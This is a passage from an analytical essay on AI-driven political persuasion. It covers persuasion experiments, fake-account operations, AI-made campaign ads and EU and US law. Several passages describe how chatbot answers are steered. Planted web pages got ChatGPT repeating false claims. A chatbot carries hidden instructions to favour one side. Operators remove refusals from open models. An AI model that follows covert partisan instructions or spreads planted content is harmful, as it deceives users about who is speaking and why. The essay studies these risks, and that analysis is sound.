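The liar's dividend is the support politicians win back by falsely calling a real scandal misinformation. The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. The false claims won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. The experiments predate the spread of convincing AI video, so video may offer less protection now. The liar's dividend also doesn't require an influence operation,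 because people only need to know what AI can do. A comparison between places with and without a particular campaign would therefore miss it.

### A study that could settle a live case

Suppose a social media platform discovers a network of AI-run accounts a few weeks before an election. It could measure their effect as follows:

1. While it investigates the network, the platform hides the network's posts from a randomly chosen half of its users.
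2. For those users, its software records each post it would otherwise have shown. Advertisers already use this technique, known as "ghost ads".
3. An independent survey firm asks people in both halves about their vote, their trust in elections and their willingness to discuss politics, before the posts are hidden and again after the election.
4. Researchers compare people who saw the posts with people who would have seen them.

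The last step avoids a problem that affected the Twitter studies, because the two groups would differ only by chance. The researchers would need the platform's full list of accounts and its records of what appeared on each user's screen. They would also need about 39,000 people in each group for a simple comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point change in the vote. If the network reached fewer than 78,000 people in total, the study might miss a 1-point effect, but that effect would be fewer than 800 switched votes.

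The experiment would require the platform to knowingly let half its users keep seeing deceptive posts, although platforms often watch a network for some time before removing it. Friends in different halves would also talk to each other, which would make the effect look smaller. Assigning whole towns at random instead of individual users would reduce this problem, but the experiment would still miss any effect that reached everyone through the national news.

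Measuring what AI added would require a different study, which researchers could run when an AI company bans an operator. They could compare the operator's output, audience and costs before and after the ban with those of similar operators who still have access. The company would have to share its records of how the operator used the model, and the platform would have to leave the accounts up for a few weeks so that researchers could isolate the ban's effect. If the operator switched to an open model and did just as well, the banned model had added little, though AI in general might still have added a lot.

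## How AI-driven influence differs from ordinary political and commercial persuasion

No single feature separates AI-driven influence from the persuasion that politicians, advertisers and newspaper owners have long practised, some of them dishonestly. Inventing speakers or hiding a sponsor is wrong whether a person or a machine writes the words. The best candidate for a real difference is that one organisation can now use AI to hold a separate conversation with each of a million people.

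### Seven proposed dividing lines

Each feature in this table might seem to mark off AI-driven influence, but ordinary persuasion sometimes has it and AI-driven influence sometimes lacks it.

| Feature | Ordinary persuasion that has it | AI-driven influence that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| The sponsor is hidden | The Federalist Papers, which Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay signed "Publius" | A campaign advertisement with AI images and the candidate's name on it |
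| The claims are false | A politician's lie | A chatbot that supports a conspiracy theory with true but selective statements |
| It bypasses reason | A perfume advertisement | A chatbot that argues from evidence |
| It targets individuals | A salesman who has studied his customer | An AI-written article that everyone sees |
| It reaches millions cheaply | A radio broadcast | One user's long conversation with a companion app |
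| It comes from abroad | The BBC World Service | Fake news that a Bangladeshi made for other Bangladeshis |
| The persuader controls the channel | A newspaper owner's editorial | Fake accounts on another company's platform |

Some of these features still make influence worse. When a sponsor is hidden, the audience loses a clue to the speaker's motives. In one operation, which Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, the operator used Claude to write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council and made sure that neither speech mentioned the Emirates. Few people mind when politicians read speeches that others wrote, because the politicians answer for what they say. But this testimony served a party to the war in Sudan, and diplomats would have taken it for the account of independent witnesses.

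In most experiments, using personal data to target people made chatbots only slightly more persuasive. Foreign origin matters mainly because citizens are supposed to decide their own elections. A foreign broadcaster that gives its name undermines that much less than one that poses as a local newspaper.

A chatbot can reach millions of people and answer each person's objections, a combination no earlier medium allowed. A television station also reaches millions but gives them all the same message. A canvasser can answer each voter's objections but meets only a few dozen voters a day.

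### What philosophers mean by manipulation

"Bypassing reason" is the hardest of the seven features to define, and philosophers have worked on it for decades. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Secrecy matters on this view because people who notice an attempt to influence them can take it into account. The definition fits an autocomplete tool that covertly favours one side of an argument.

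Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, replies that manipulation can be open. He imagines Zaire, an expert in online marketing who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why she is seeing them but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk also objects that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would stop being manipulation as soon as the victim saw through it. Governments might then conclude that they should teach the public to spot manipulation and take no action against the manipulators.

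Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. The ideals are that beliefs are true, emotions suit the situation, and people pay most attention to what matters most for their decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Shakespeare's Iago, who fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions.

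Critics point to nagging and peer pressure, which seem manipulative but need not trick anyone. Noggle tried to answer them in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020). He argues, roughly, that people who give in to such pressure act against their own better judgement, which is also a kind of mistake.

*Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) examines the approach taken in Noggle's 1996 account, which judges influence by the influencer's own standards. Under this approach, if a man spreads a false rumour because he believes it, he isn't manipulating anyone. Other philosophers would say he might be, because they judge influence by whether the belief is really faulty. Their approach is easier to apply to a chatbot, since nobody is sure whether a chatbot believes anything.

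Klenk defines manipulation as "careless influence", meaning that the manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something and doesn't care whether the method shows that person any reasons for it. The reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues used comes close to this because it picked replies only for their predicted effect on opinion. Those replies tended to contain more facts, but the system would have sent flattery if flattery had worked better. An advertiser who tests twenty versions of an ad and keeps the one that sells most is equally careless in Klenk's sense.

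Klenk accepts that his definition also covers parents who coax small children, and he suspects that careless influence is often permissible. So the definition alone is not enough to decide which campaigns to stop.

None of these definitions separates AI influence from ordinary persuasion. Critics have accused advertisers of manipulation since at least 1958, when the economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared consumers to a man assailed by demons that made him want silk shirts and chamber pots. The business ethicist Michael Phillips later collected extensive evidence that such critics vastly overestimate what advertising can do. Appeals to emotion are not always manipulative either. Few people would call a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet manipulation, even though it may tell smokers nothing new.

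By most of these standards, a chatbot that gives a voter 25 mostly accurate facts is better than a perfume advertisement. But it gives him those facts in nine minutes, which is too fast for him to check them, and participants in experiments were very poor at telling which claims were false.

### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, by Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and Quan Le, compares chatbots with existing campaign advertisements. Its two experiments involved 19,145 participants and seven models. In the first, in August 2025, some people talked to a chatbot, some watched a 30-to-60-second campaign video, and a control group saw nothing political.

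| Position | Effect of chatbots (percentage points) | Effect of the advertisement (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| For in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants | 20.3 | 13.5 |
| Against a $15 minimum wage | 13.6 | 5.9 |

The minimum-wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault left viewers with a blank page instead of the advertisement. The researchers had to take the advertisement's effect from an earlier study and adjust for differences between the two groups of participants.

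One study concludes that newer models are now more persuasive than campaign advertisements. That may be right, but a typical conversation ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot, so it probably took much longer than watching the video advertisement. In an earlier experiment on the same tuition policy, a three-minute film was about as persuasive as a chatbot. Part of the chatbots' advantage may therefore come from getting more of the participants' time, which a campaign would find hard to do outside an experiment.

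The second experiment, in November 2025, compared newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 18.7 points on average, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. These averages are imprecise, with standard errors of three to five points. The evidence for this ranking is stronger on the minimum wage alone, where Claude's effect was 16.7 points and Grok's was 10.7, each with a standard error of 1.4.

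All four models were also more persuasive when they argued for the liberal position. The researchers can't tell whether the models argue that side better or whether the conservatives in their sample were easier to persuade. A company that gave its chatbot to both parties on equal terms might still help one of them more.

### Party leaders, newspapers and feeds

A politician can sometimes change supporters' minds without giving any reasons. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) tested this with 4,531 Americans and 24 policy issues. They showed people arguments, the position of their own party's leader (Donald Trump or Joe Biden), or both. The leader's position often moved people more than the arguments did. But the arguments worked about as well even when the leader disagreed with them, so loyalty to a leader did not stop people from responding to evidence.

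Voters without time to study an issue such as water policy may do well to follow a leader who shares their values. But because voters follow leaders, a politician speaking publicly can have an effect that an AI campaign would need millions of conversations to match.

Newspaper owners have had similar power. Before the 1997 British election, *The Sun* and several other papers switched their support to Labour. The political scientists Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz compared these papers' readers with similar people who read other papers or none, and estimated that the switch persuaded 10% to 25% of the readers to vote Labour. The readers had little reason to expect the switch, since they had chosen papers that used to back the other side.

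Social media companies influence users mainly by choosing which posts to show them. In a 2023 experiment on X, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to either the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards conservative positions on issues such as the criminal investigations into Trump and the war in Ukraine. People who switched away from it did not move back. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the switch.

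This may also explain why an experiment during the 2020 US election found no significant effect on political attitudes when Facebook and Instagram users lost their algorithmic feeds for three months. The experiment measured only the effect of switching the algorithm off, after years in which the algorithm could have shaped whom people followed.

The X experiment shows that a company can shift opinion with software that generates no text, though it doesn't show that Elon Musk, who owns the platform, intended the effect. Musk's company xAI also runs the chatbot Grok, whose political instructions changed twice in early 2025. An owner with both a feed and a chatbot can use both to favour the same views.

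### AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Political campaigns also use AI openly in ordinary advertising. By one count, American campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). About 90% of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party.

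Campaigns paid $187 million to show these advertisements. That figure doesn't measure how much AI saved in making them or whether AI changed any votes. The comparison with 2024 is also shaky, since it implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 that year, and researchers may have missed much of the earlier material.

*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) describes how one research group looks for political ads that use AI. The group follows news reports, searches for AI disclaimers and checks for images that seem artificial. By September it had found 164 such ads, up from 33 in May. It has probably missed some, because all three methods can fail when a campaign uses AI carefully and doesn't mention it.

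The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* reports that 48% of the advertisements found by May carried an AI disclaimer. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that by October, more than 70% of AI campaign videos had no disclaimer. The true unlabeled share may be higher, because labeled advertisements are easier to find.

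Much AI-generated persuasion does what older techniques could do. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes a video that Senator John Cornyn posted without any disclosure, which used AI to depict his rival Wesley Hunt as a "show dog". No viewer would mistake it for real footage, and a cartoonist could have made the same joke.

An October 2025 video from the National Republican Senatorial Committee is a harder case. It showed Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, saying of a government shutdown that "every day gets better for us". Schumer had said this to a reporter, but the committee had no footage of it, so it generated the video with AI. The committee put its name and a small AI label on the video, but viewers who missed the label would think they had watched him say it.

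Campaigns have long printed damaging quotations next to unflattering photographs. Viewers know that the campaign chose the photograph. In the Schumer video, the campaign also chose his tone of voice and expression, which people use to judge what a speaker means.

### Influencing a chatbot's answers

Companies and politicians also want chatbots to describe them favourably. Marketing firms sell help with this as "generative engine optimisation", a name adapted from "search engine optimisation", the older trade of getting websites to the top of search results. In 2023 Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues found that adding quotations, statistics and citations to a web page could make it up to 40% more visible in AI-written answers.

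A candidate who publishes a clear and accurate page about her tax plan is doing ordinary campaigning, even if she hopes a chatbot will quote it. But the same method also works for false claims. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain wrote a page on his website ranking himself as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the claim.

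Governments buy this service too. A 2025 filing under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act showed that Clock Tower X, a firm run by Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, had a contract worth about $6 million to promote Israel's views. The work included building websites meant to affect how GPT models discuss Israel. The client's name is in a public register, but someone who asks a chatbot about Gaza won't see the register, and the answer may combine the firm's material with independent reporting.

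Companies have also begun to sell advertising inside chatbots. OpenAI started testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. It promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers and exclude topics such as politics and health. Such advertisements are much like those beside search results.

A problem would arise if payment could change a chatbot's answers. Brian Tang and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its replies, and many participants did not notice that they were reading advertising. People who ask for advice about a mattress expect the adviser to be on their side, which they would not expect of a billboard.

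### Agencies that sell both

In two of the operations Anthropic described in September 2026, an advertising or marketing business ran fake accounts alongside ordinary commercial work. One was the French agency LKM, and the other was a Kenyan marketer who used the same template for political posts and retail brands. To promote a shop, the marketer turned a single announcement into posts that seemed to come from ordinary people, with a link in every fifth one.

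The posts about electricity prices and the posts about a shop are useful to compare because they differed only in subject. Both were deceptive because the people supposedly writing them did not exist. The retail posts were therefore manipulation too, since an honest advertisement for the shop would have carried the shop's name.

Paying people to pose as unprompted supporters is also an old practice. Anthropic notes that Kenyan agencies commonly pay local influencers to push a message. AI let one person write all the posts, but the customer was still buying the appearance of unprompted support.

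### Do people accept AI campaigners?

People may object to AI campaigning even when it is honest. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name a political issue that mattered to them. Each person then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to talk to them about it. The researchers randomly varied whether the campaign would use a human or an AI chatbot, and whether it aimed to inform or persuade.

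The table gives the effects on seven-point scales, with the American figure first.

| Judgement | Persuading instead of informing | Using AI instead of a human |
|---|---|---|
| It threatens my freedom to decide | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| It is acceptable | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
| I think worse of the organisation | +0.38 / +0.40 | +0.55 / +0.48 |
| I would take part | −0.18 / −0.23 | +0.02 / −0.03 |

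People felt threatened mainly by the attempt to persuade them, whoever made it. They objected to AI because they saw it as an improper way to run a campaign, and they thought worse of the organisation behind the campaign. The researchers had expected AI to make persuasion seem more threatening, but found no sign of this. In Britain, several of the objections to AI were weaker when the campaign was trying to persuade.

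Using AI did not measurably affect whether people would take part. British participants who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to talking to the chatbot, perhaps because disagreeing with a machine is less awkward.

These participants judged a description of the chatbot without talking to it, so their reactions to a real one might be milder or stronger. In a March 2026 Marist poll cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026), 85% of Americans surveyed thought AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about the midterms.

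If voters think less of campaigns that admit to using AI, campaigns have a reason not to disclose it. Voters' disapproval doesn't prove that AI outreach is wrong, since people often dislike a new technology and then get used to it.

### Where the law draws the line

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since 2 February 2025. A regulator has to establish four things:

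1. An AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

A separate rule covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the Act's preamble, lawful, common advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

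The article works far better against fraud than against small effects on very many people. An app that used fake romantic partners to defraud Europeans of their savings would probably meet all four conditions. A chatbot that covertly favoured one political party would be much harder to ban, because it might shift a few votes in a hundred, and a regulator would struggle to show that this caused significant harm.

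Article 50 of the Act deals with disclosure rather than harm. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell people they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious, and anyone who publishes a deepfake has had to say so. AI-written text on matters of public interest must also be labelled, with a large exception for text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. Companies must also add machine-readable marks to synthetic content, though lawmakers gave systems already on the market until December 2026 to comply.

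The EU regulates political advertising separately, whether or not it involves AI. Since October 2025, political advertisements have had to show who sponsored them, what they cost and whether they were targeted. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy them in the three months before an election. In response, Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU.

The United States has "essentially no federal regulation" of AI in political advertisements, according to The Express Tribune (2026). *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley, counts more than 30 states with laws on such advertisements by June 2026. Most of these laws require a label, and some ban certain deepfakes. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame this patchwork of rules for the many advertisements that don't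 disclose their use of AI.

Enforcement can also come too late to help voters. OPB (2026) reported in July that Oregon was investigating whether Jonathan Lockwood, a Republican candidate for Congress, had broken its disclosure law with a series of AI videos. He had already lost his primary in May.

The US Constitution limits such laws. The Supreme Court has protected anonymous leaflets and even some deliberate lies, such as a false claim to have won a medal. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI content about elections. Christopher Kohls had challenged it after parodying a Kamala Harris advertisement with an imitation of her voice. Courts have been more willing to uphold rules that make campaigns disclose who paid for an advertisement, and states can still punish fraud and defamation.

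American law is stricter about commercial persuasion than political persuasion. Since October 2024, a Federal Trade Commission rule has banned fake customer reviews, including AI-written ones, and a marketer who invents them can face a fine. Inventing testimonials from voters may break only a platform's rules.

Older laws sometimes apply to AI cases too. In January 2024 the political consultant Steve Kramer sent New Hampshire voters recorded calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million for disguising the number the calls came from.

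### Is AI only cheaper, or new in kind?

One view is that AI only makes old methods of persuasion cheaper. The best evidence for it comes from a contest between an AI and expert debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over them disappeared. Most influence operations also look much as they did before language models, and still fail because they lack an audience. Someone who holds this view would regulate fake accounts, undisclosed sponsors and fraud, and pay little attention to which software wrote the text.

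The other view is that interactive persuasion is new in kind. Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can answer a reader who says that his brother lost his job to an immigrant, and it can answer other readers' different objections as well. In experiments, a conversation moved opinion further than a written message by the same model. The equal-speed experiment also supports this view, because the AI's advantage came from writing 300 words in a second, which no human can do outside the laboratory.

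People who hold this view can also argue that a chatbot is easier to control than human canvassers. A party that wants ten thousand canvassers to spread a lie has to recruit them, and some will refuse, soften it or tell a journalist. Someone who controls a chatbot can change what it tells millions of people with one paragraph of instructions. A model may refuse some requests, but its developer decides which, and an operator with an open model can remove the refusals.

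Most of the campaigns that investigators have caught fit the argument about cost. The argument about conversation concerns what a popular chatbot could do, and the evidence for it comes mostly from experiments with paid participants. I would expect any difference in kind from ordinary persuasion to appear first in the chatbots people consult every day, because these already have an audience.

### Five cases compared

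The first three cases in this table are a conventional television advertisement, the Schumer video and the Kenyan marketer's political posts. The fourth is a chatbot that a campaign runs under its own name, like those Lin and colleagues tested on voters. The fifth is a popular chatbot with hidden instructions to favour one side, like the one Velez and colleagues built.

| Case | Does the audience know the sponsor? | Are the claims true? | Are the speakers real? | Could the audience assess the reasons? | Would it have happened at this scale without AI? |
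|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television advertisement | Yes | Often selective | Usually | Partly, since it gives few reasons | Yes |
| Schumer video | Yes | The quotation is real, the footage is not | A real man, but a fake performance | Partly, if they notice the label | Yes, as a printed quotation |
| Kenyan posts | No | Unclear | No | No, because the apparent public support is part of the argument | Probably, with paid influencers |
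| Campaign's own chatbot | Yes | Mostly, with errors | No, but users know it | Partly, since it makes more claims than they can check | No |
| Chatbot with hidden instructions | No | Mostly, with errors | No, but users know it | Less well, since they don't know it has taken a side | No |
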